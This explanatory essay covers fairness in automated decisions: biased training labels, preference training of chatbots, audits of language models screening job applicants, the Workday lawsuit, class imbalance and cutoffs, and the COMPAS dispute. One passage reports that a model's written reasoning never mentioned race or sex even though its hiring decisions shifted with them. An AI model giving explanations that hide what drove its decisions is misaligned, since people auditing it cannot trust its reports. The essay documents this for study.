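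Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to *St. George's Medical School* (1988) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. The Commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school, and the school offered places to three people it had rejected. These are official findings, whereas the conversations come from Collier's memory more than 30 years later.

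Sixty people are 3% of 2,000. The program and the assessors had disagreed about a larger share of applicants than that, so a high rate of agreement was very little evidence of fairness. The make-up of the student body was no better as evidence, because the application form didn't record race and nobody could compare the share of minority students with the share of minority applicants. St George's looked like one of the fairer London schools because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The Commission recommended adding a question about race to the form.

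An outsider could not have used Collier's method to find out whether Westminster's selectors were more or less fair than Franglen's program, because a human selector who has read a form once can't read it afresh with a different name at the top. The program could process the same applicant twice, which made the discrimination much easier to prove.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The better-known case is less well documented. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said that a team in Edinburgh had been working since 2014 on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

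By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models did not rate men and women neutrally for software developer and other technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but other words could still have the same effect. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

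Dastin's report never says what the label was, so it doesn't establish that the program learned from sexist recruiters, as people often claim. If the models learned which applicants Amazon had hired, prejudice in past hiring could have produced the penalty, and the fault calls for different labels. If they learned what a typical Amazon résumé looked like, a rare word such as "women's" could have lowered the rating even if every recruiter had been fair, and the fault calls for a different idea of a good applicant.

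It is also not clear that the tool kept anyone from being hired. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Amazon ended the project both because of bias and because the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

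### Paid annotators

When no past decisions exist, developers pay annotators, often recruited online, to read thousands of items and label each by answering a question, such as whether a post is offensive. Several people usually label each item, and the developer keeps the majority answer.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined widely used collections of tweets labelled in this way. Tweets with features of African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive". Programs trained on the collections learned this pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in that dialect or its writer identified as African American.

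A higher rate of "offensive" labels doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since the tweets in the two dialects might have differed in content. The researchers' experiment with annotators is stronger evidence because it kept the tweets the same. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original labels therefore reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), a later paper by Sap and other colleagues, found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

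### What a majority vote discards

Suppose 100 people judge a post, and 70 say it is acceptable (0) while 30 say it is offensive (1). A majority vote labels the post 0. A program that guesses 0.3 then has a loss of ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, so training pushes the guess down towards 0. If the developer keeps all 100 labels instead, the average loss is 0.105 for a guess of 0.3 and 0.15 for a guess of 0. The best guess is then 0.3, which preserves the size of the disagreement because it equals the share of people who found the post offensive.

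A developer might pay only three people to label each post. If each has a 30% chance of finding the post offensive, the majority will call it offensive about 22% of the time. Of 1,000 equally divisive posts, about 220 would then be labelled plainly offensive and 780 plainly acceptable in the training data, only because different people happened to be asked.

Even the figure of 0.3 doesn't show who the 30 people are. They might be scattered across the population, or they might be all 30 members of the group that the post insults. Both cases give the same average and the same vote, so the developer has to record who gave which label to tell them apart.

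In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a single program to predict each annotator's answer separately. It matched or beat programs trained on the majority vote, even at predicting the majority vote, and the spread of its predictions showed which items were contentious. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgements count, for example by specifying a jury with six women and six men. When people who work on content moderation chose their own juries, 14% of the program's decisions changed. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, research teams competed on the same data to predict both the split of opinion and individual annotators' answers.

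With these methods, a moderator must still choose whether to remove the post or leave it up, and a developer who preserves minority views might also preserve a racist annotator's opinion. But if the individual labels are kept, someone can make the choice about the post openly and revise it later, which isn't possible when only a 0 is stored.

### Training a language model on preferences

Most chatbots get part of their training from the same kind of paid judgement. A common method has three steps.

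1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, a standard formula turns the two scores into a prediction:

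chance that people prefer answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score 1 − score 2))

If 70% of people prefer answer 1, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is about 0.85. The reward model keeps the 70 to 30 split, but the third step can lose it. A language model trained only for the highest score should give answer 1 every time. Developers usually add a penalty for differing from the original model, and the result depends on the penalty's weight. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the ideal solution gives answer 1 in 70% of cases with a weight of 1, 84% with a weight of 0.5, and more than 99.9% with a weight of 0.1. At the lowest of these weights, the 30% who preferred the other answer almost never see it.

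The preferences come from particular people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use the models. They wrote the contractors' instructions, so the data also reflected the company's view of a good answer.

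Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Recruiting more varied annotators is therefore not enough. If a model's two answers express much the same values, the annotator cannot choose one that expresses different values.

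In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream White English. The models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and often scored them lower. A language model trained on such scores would be rewarded for avoiding the dialect, even if no annotator intended that.

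### Language models as recruiters

Employers now use language models to screen applicants. Researchers test these models as Collier tested the program at St George's, by changing the applicant's apparent identity but not the qualifications. Economists have long tested human employers the same way, using fictitious applications. In one experiment with more than 83,000 such applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

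*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this design to 14 language models. It used 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. Each model considered one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the same answer to both applicants in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

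Other tests give different results. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from around 2023 about hiring, qualifications and pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details about the employer. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used a Japanese setting. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared several ways of asking the question.

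| Test | Models | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Offer a telephone interview? | Oldest favours White and male names; later ones favour Black and female names or show no gap |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | Hire? How much pay? | Women 14% likelier to be hired, but most models offer them less |
| Keita and colleagues | 5, including GPT-4o-mini | What salary? | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
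| Karvonen and Marks | 7 or more, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Interview, given company details? | Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | 5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | What score? | Women 0.16 points higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No reliable difference |

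### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict arises because the tests asked different questions. Gerszberg and colleagues found both patterns in one study: the models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but most of the models recommended lower pay for them. The study would have reported a bias against men if it had asked only about hiring, or against women if it had asked only about pay.

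The clues to an applicant's identity also differ. Keita and colleagues changed the applicant's description as well as the name, so one version was Mrs. Emily Walker, "understanding" and a "people manager", and another was Mr. Ryan Allen, "technical" and a "technical lead". The higher salaries for men were therefore partly a response to these words. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap isn't a reaction to sex alone, but it still matters in practice if real references and résumés describe men and women this differently.

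Adding context to a prompt can create a gap that does not appear in a simple test. Karvonen and Marks instructed every model not to discriminate, and in short, plain prompts the instruction worked. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With details about the technology company Meta, three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap persisted after the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

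The researchers picked out 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer who checked only the explanations would miss the bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran examined how the test itself affects the results. When they showed a model four identical applications under different names, it always ranked them equal. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. A tie under those conditions is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary screening, so the researchers also hid the comparison among other applications of varying quality. After they added more data, Black and White applicants differed in the hiring rankings by less than a hundredth of a place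 on average. Appearing first in the list improved an applicant's ranking by about a tenth of a place.

They made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. At the usual threshold, about two of these would look significant by chance, and none was significant after correcting for this. Black names got slightly higher ratings in hiring, by 0.047 on a five-point scale. This is the best evidence here that recent models show little bias when the prompt is plain and the name is the only clue. But the study used just 12 basic profiles in each field and short prompts with no company details, so it doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks.

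Race and sex can also interact, as they did in *Gender Shades*. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier test with more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. It also describes a test of programs that turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job. These programs favoured White names in 85% of comparisons.

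Gao and colleagues suggest that newer models favour Black and female applicants because developers' later training, which includes preference training, overcorrected a bias learned from ordinary text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they used only one model as the "before" in their comparison. The older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested already favoured women in hiring. The size and direction of a gap depend so much on the model, the question and the prompt that an employer can't rely on any of these studies to show that its own system is unbiased. A preference for a previously disadvantaged group is also harmful, since a man whom a model rejects because of his name has the same complaint as a woman rejected because of hers.

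### What outsiders can see in the Workday case

People who apply for real jobs cannot rerun a model with a different name, as the researchers in these studies could. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large companies use to handle applications. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that he alleges he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. He and the other plaintiffs also allege that the tools learn what a desirable applicant looks like from employers' existing workforces. If so, the tools would be using past human decisions as the right answer. Workday disputes this and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

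No court has yet decided who is right, only which claims can go forward. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed claims that its tools have an unequal effect. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 the judge also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software flags signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

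Unequal outcomes alone would not show that the software caused them. Suppose one job has a 10% acceptance rate for both groups and another has a 2% rate for both. If 750 members of group A apply for the first job and 250 for the second, 80 get an offer. If 250 members of group B apply for the first and 750 for the second, 40 get an offer. Group A's overall success rate is twice as high, even though the groups have equal acceptance rates at each job. A biased ranking by the software could produce the same totals, and so could a biased recruiter who ignored the ranking.

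Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises several arguments of this kind from Workday's court filings. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any feature scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data handed over for the case did not include it. St George's records had a similar gap when the Commission asked for race to be added to the form.

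Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail everywhere. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million offers, or about 8 offers per 100 applications. If a tool halved an applicant's chances, from 8% to 4%, the failure rate would rise only from 92% to 96%. Accounts from people who joined a lawsuit over rejections could not reveal that difference, but comparing success rates by group for similar jobs with the feature on and off might.

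The most direct evidence would come from rerunning stored applications through each feature with one detail changed. Mobley's résumé, for instance, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race. When Karvonen and Marks added Morehouse or another historically Black university to résumés, the language models they tested favoured those candidates. That result doesn't establish how Workday's tools behave, because they are different programs, and only someone with access to Workday's tools could run the same test on them.

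Such a test would measure the tool's effect on a score, not on who gets the job. Workday says that employers make the decisions, but the score may still influence them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred some races. Even when the AI's bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

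## Cutoffs, rare outcomes and unequal errors

Even an accurate score trained on correct labels can lead to very unequal decisions once someone picks a cutoff. The choice of cutoff matters most when the outcome is rare.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. A program that never flags a claim is 99% accurate but detects no fraud. Another program catches 80 of the fraudulent claims but also flags 300 honest ones. It makes 320 mistakes, so its accuracy is 96.8%. An insurer that chose by accuracy would pick the program that never flags a claim.

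A program can flag nothing even when its probabilities are right. If the most suspicious claims have a 30% chance of being fraudulent, none reaches a 50% cutoff. *Class imbalance* means that one outcome is much rarer than another, whatever the mix of groups.

### Rebalancing the training data

Developers often deal with class imbalance by making the rare outcome look common during training. The insurer could keep its 100 frauds and a random 100 of the 9,900 honest claims, which is *undersampling*. It could copy the frauds until it has as many frauds as honest claims, which is *oversampling*. A popular variant called SMOTE creates new cases that lie between similar real ones, so two frauds for $4,000 and $6,000 might produce a third for $5,200. *Cost weighting* reweights cases by outcome, here by counting each fraud 99 times.

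All four methods train the program as if half of all claims were fraudulent, and this raises its estimates. If each fraud counts *k* times and the true probability of fraud is *p*, the best-fitting estimate becomes:

distorted probability = *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *k* = 99, a claim with a 1% chance of being fraudulent gets a score of 50%, and one with a 10% chance gets 92%. Discarding 98 of every 99 honest claims has the same effect. The formula is less accurate for SMOTE, which also changes what a typical fraud looks like.

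The distortion doesn't change the order of the claims. A cutoff of 50% on the new scores selects the same claims as a cutoff of 1% on the old ones, so in theory rebalancing has the same effect as lowering the cutoff, except that it also makes the probabilities inaccurate.

Tests on real data mostly agree. In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained medical prediction models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. None of the three methods improved the ranking of patients, and the AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The mean squared error of the probabilities rose by 0.029 to 0.080. These are large increases, since giving every patient a risk of 10% has an error of only 0.09 when one in ten has the outcome. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, describes a 2022 study by van den Goorbergh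 and colleagues in which rebalancing caught more of the rare cases, but no more than a lower cutoff did.

The damage depends on the method. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted and actual rates on five public datasets. The gap was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with cost weighting, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. The increases from cost weighting, SMOTE and oversampling are much smaller than the formula implies. This is probably because extra weight on some training examples changes little when a program can fit nearly all of them, as Liu's could.

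Undersampling did the most harm on a dataset with only 34 positive cases among 2,417, where the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 records, because a balanced sample of that size gave almost the same result. But undersampling also produces a balanced sample of that size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small size from the effect of the balancing. A program that had learned only the artificial half-and-half mix would be off by about 0.49.

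Developers can often repair the probabilities afterwards by adjusting them on held-back records with the real mix of outcomes. In Liu's tests, this cut SMOTE's gap to about 0.02, lower than with no rebalancing. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, which the review also covers, such repairs did not always work. Training on the real mix and moving the cutoff is usually simpler.

### Where to put the cutoff

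Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, and that correct decisions cost nothing. For a claim whose probability of fraud is *p*, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

flag when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff should be 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. At that probability, the expected harm from flagging a case (0.9 × 1) equals the expected harm from not flagging it (0.1 × 9). A cutoff of 50% is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful. Using accuracy as the measure makes the same assumption, because it gives every mistake the same weight.

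The insurer can also use the formula to choose between its two programs. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the program that never flags anything costs 100 × 9 = 900 units, and the other costs 20 × 9 + 300 = 480. If both mistakes cost the same, the totals are 100 and 320, and the insurer would do better to flag nothing. The two programs cost the same when a miss costs 3.75 times as much as a false alarm.

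The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities. If the insurer applied its 10% cutoff to the distorted scores from the rebalanced data, it would flag every claim with a real risk above about 0.1%.

### Who decides what an error costs

An insurer can estimate the cost of each kind of error in dollars. A court deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to compare months in jail with the harm of a possible crime, and no dataset shows how much weight to give each. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. Those figures imply cutoffs from 28% down to about 6%. A defendant with a 20% risk could therefore be above one official's cutoff and below another's, even if both officials agreed on the risk.

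*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses a version of the formula that also counts the harm of jailing people who would have offended. Under it, a court should detain a defendant when the risk of offending exceeds the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cutoff is 25%.

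The organisation that runs a program usually sets the ratio, and it tends to count its own costs. The lender in the earlier example, with $30 to gain and $70 to lose on each loan, refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 30%. If it also counted a $40 harm to each reliable applicant it refuses, the cutoff would rise to 50%. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower it again. Applicants normally have no say in these two figures, although both matter greatly to them.

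Sometimes nobody appears to have chosen the ratio. COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A judge who treats "medium" as a warning is applying a cutoff that came with the software.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores by name and date of birth with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated every score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The last row of the table gives the *precision*, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

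| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

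The maker, then called Northpointe, analysed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a flag meant much the same for both groups because the precision was similar. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica's own table supports Northpointe on precision, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which rows of the table matter.

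Some critics said ProPublica's cutoff was too low. Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates remained at a higher cutoff, and also among defendants with few earlier offences who faced only minor charges. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

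If a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a medium or high score, 44.9% of Black defendants who would not reoffend would get the longer sentence, compared with 23.5% of White defendants who would not reoffend. On average, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more than their White counterparts (12 × the difference between the two rates). If these scores brought help instead, such as drug treatment or a job scheme, the people with most reason to complain would be reoffenders who got no help because they scored low. This would happen to 47.7% of White reoffenders and 28.0% of Black ones.

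### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that if a program is equally precise for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless it predicts perfectly. For example, suppose the program has a precision of 60% and misses 40% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| Base rate | Reoffenders | Correctly flagged | All flagged | Wrongly flagged | Non-reoffenders | False positive rate |
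|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 500 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 300 | 120 | 700 | 17% |

With fewer reoffenders to catch, the program makes fewer correct flags, and at the same precision it must also make fewer wrong ones. Those wrong flags are spread over more non-reoffenders.

The general formula follows the same steps. Out of everyone in a group, the share whom the program flags correctly is *p*(1 − FNR), where *p* is the base rate and FNR the false negative rate. If PPV stands for precision, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group whom the program flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

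FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is an identity, so it holds for any program and any human judge. A developer can keep precision equal and equalise either the false positive rates or the false negative rates, but not both, or can give up equal precision. In Broward County, keeping precision equal and equalising the false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal precision may be the best choice in at least some cases.

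In the same period, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

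The theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly. Let *x* be the average score of people in a group who have the outcome, and *y* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, then *p* must be too, unless *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. In that case prediction is perfect, and the equation holds for any *p* because both sides are zero.

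The 100 borrowers from the start illustrate this. Their scores were calibrated, but reliable borrowers averaged 0.15 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Aiming for approximate fairness doesn't help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't guarantee it, since a program may still use worse information about one group.

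### Should error rates be equal?

The theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up. The case for equal error rates starts from the people who bear the errors. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of jail than a White defendant who would not have reoffended, and it does little for either of them if flags are right equally often in both groups.

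Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a false positive rate depends heavily on how risk is spread within a group, so it is a poor measure of whether a court treated anyone unfairly. They imagine that prosecutors start charging many Black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants are low-risk, so the court releases them. In the Broward data, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score. Adding 1,000 people with low scores who did not reoffend would cut the false positive rate from 45% to 29%, even though the only change in treatment would be harsher treatment of those 1,000 people.

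Making a program less informative can also narrow the gap in false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own estimates of violent reoffending from the Broward data, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White ones, and set the cutoff at 25%. They then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

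A less wasteful way to equalise the rates is to use different cutoffs, here about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White ones. (One sentence of the paper swaps these figures, but its argument only makes sense this way round.) The court would then jail a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, since more White people would go to jail for little benefit, and most victims of violence live in the offender's own community.

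Corbett-Davies and Goel convincingly warn against treating a gap in error rates as proof of a double standard, but their argument does not lessen the burden on people who are wrongly flagged. It also assumes that an error is equally harmful whoever it affects, which they accept may be false. For instance, if jailing Black defendants did more social damage, that could justify a higher cutoff for them.

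Their argument does not vindicate Northpointe either, because they also consider calibration a weak guarantee. Suppose a bank wants to avoid Black customers, who mostly live in areas with high default rates. It could score applicants by postcode alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If Black and White residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank refuses many reliable Black applicants whom it could easily have identified.

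COMPAS scores are not calibrated across men and women. In Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who applied one cutoff to both would treat women as riskier than they were. ProPublica noted that Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use.

### Doubts about the base rates

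Both sides of this argument rely on the recorded base rates, but a third group of critics distrusts those rates. COMPAS data count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova points out that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in her latest figures, so some people recorded as "did not reoffend" probably did. If police catch offenders more often in the group with the 51% rate, part of the gap between that rate and the other group's 39% comes from policing. If the true rates were equal, the theorem would not rule out a program that met all three conditions, but nobody could confirm from arrest records that a program met them.

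One partial remedy is to predict only arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe depend less on where police patrol. A gap remains in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for a violent offence, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. They regard the difference as real and as a product of past social and economic discrimination.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset also contained too many reoffenders, because the reporters had applied the two-year limit inconsistently. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, since each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. Precision, however, depends on the share of defendants who reoffended. Putting the corrected base rate into Chouldechova's identity, with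 the error rates unchanged, lowers precision for all defendants from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore had little effect on ProPublica's main finding, but it made a COMPAS flag look more reliable than it was.

### Separate cutoffs and what they cost

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to equalise error rates without retraining a program, by choosing a cutoff for each group. Under the paper's rule of *equal opportunity*, the same share of applicants who would repay gets a loan in every group. A stricter rule, *equalized odds*, also requires the share of applicants who would default but still get a loan to be the same in every group.

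They tested the rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial and ethnic groups. Their imaginary lender broke even when 82% of borrowers kept up with all their debts.

| Rule for the cutoffs | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same default risk in every group | 100% |
| Same credit score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Same share of each group accepted | 69.8% |

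Under the first two rules, reliable Black applicants were much less likely to get a loan than other reliable applicants. Equal opportunity removed that difference and reduced profit by about 7%. Equalized odds reduced profit further because the scores were less informative for some groups, and under this rule the lender can't be more accurate about the other groups. The lender has to decide some applications by lottery to equalize the accuracy.

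A lender can achieve equal opportunity by helping one group or by hurting the other. Suppose the example has ten times as many borrowers, 1,000 instead of 100, and the lender still gains $30 or loses $70 on each loan.

| Policy | Reliable applicants accepted in A | Reliable applicants accepted in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who scores 0.1 | 90% | 60% | $12,000 |
| Also lend to three-quarters of B's members who score 0.6 | 90% | 90% | $5,250 |
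| Instead refuse a third of A's members who score 0.1 | 60% | 60% | about $9,300 |

A lender that only had to satisfy the rule would choose the last policy, which helps nobody in group B. Under the second policy, 60% of the additional borrowers in group B would default, which could damage their credit for years. The example exaggerates the harm because it has only two possible scores, but a regulator who demands equal rates should also specify whether the lender may raise or lower them.

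Hardt and colleagues offer a different argument for the rule, based on incentives. Under an ordinary cutoff, a group whose records are uninformative loses loans and cannot improve the lender's data. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, so the lender has a reason to improve them. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates can differ even when predictions are equally good for both groups, as they were in the Broward data. The lender or court would then bear the burden of a difference in base rates, which better data may not remove.

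Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on their own test. They describe one score that adds points for group membership and another that uses only income, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Most people would judge the two very differently, yet the scores, outcomes and groups can have exactly the same statistics in both cases. No test based on those three things alone can tell the two apart, so an auditor also has to know what the features mean.

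### How people use a program trained on a skewed mix

In courts and hospitals, a person usually sees the program's output and makes the decision, so the effect of class imbalance also depends on how people respond to that output. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* with 46 members of the public in the UK. Participants read a list of symptoms and decided whether an imaginary patient in Europe had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They then saw a program's diagnosis and could change their answer. The instructions made clear that colds are very common and dengue very rare.

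Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two programs. The researchers trained the first on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the second on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The first scored 82.8% on its training data and 81.9% on a balanced test, while the second scored 95.0% and 73.2%. The researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each program so that both appeared equally accurate.

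| | Balanced program | Unbalanced program |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, program right: participant switched to the right answer | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right, program wrong: participant kept the right answer | 58% | 75% |

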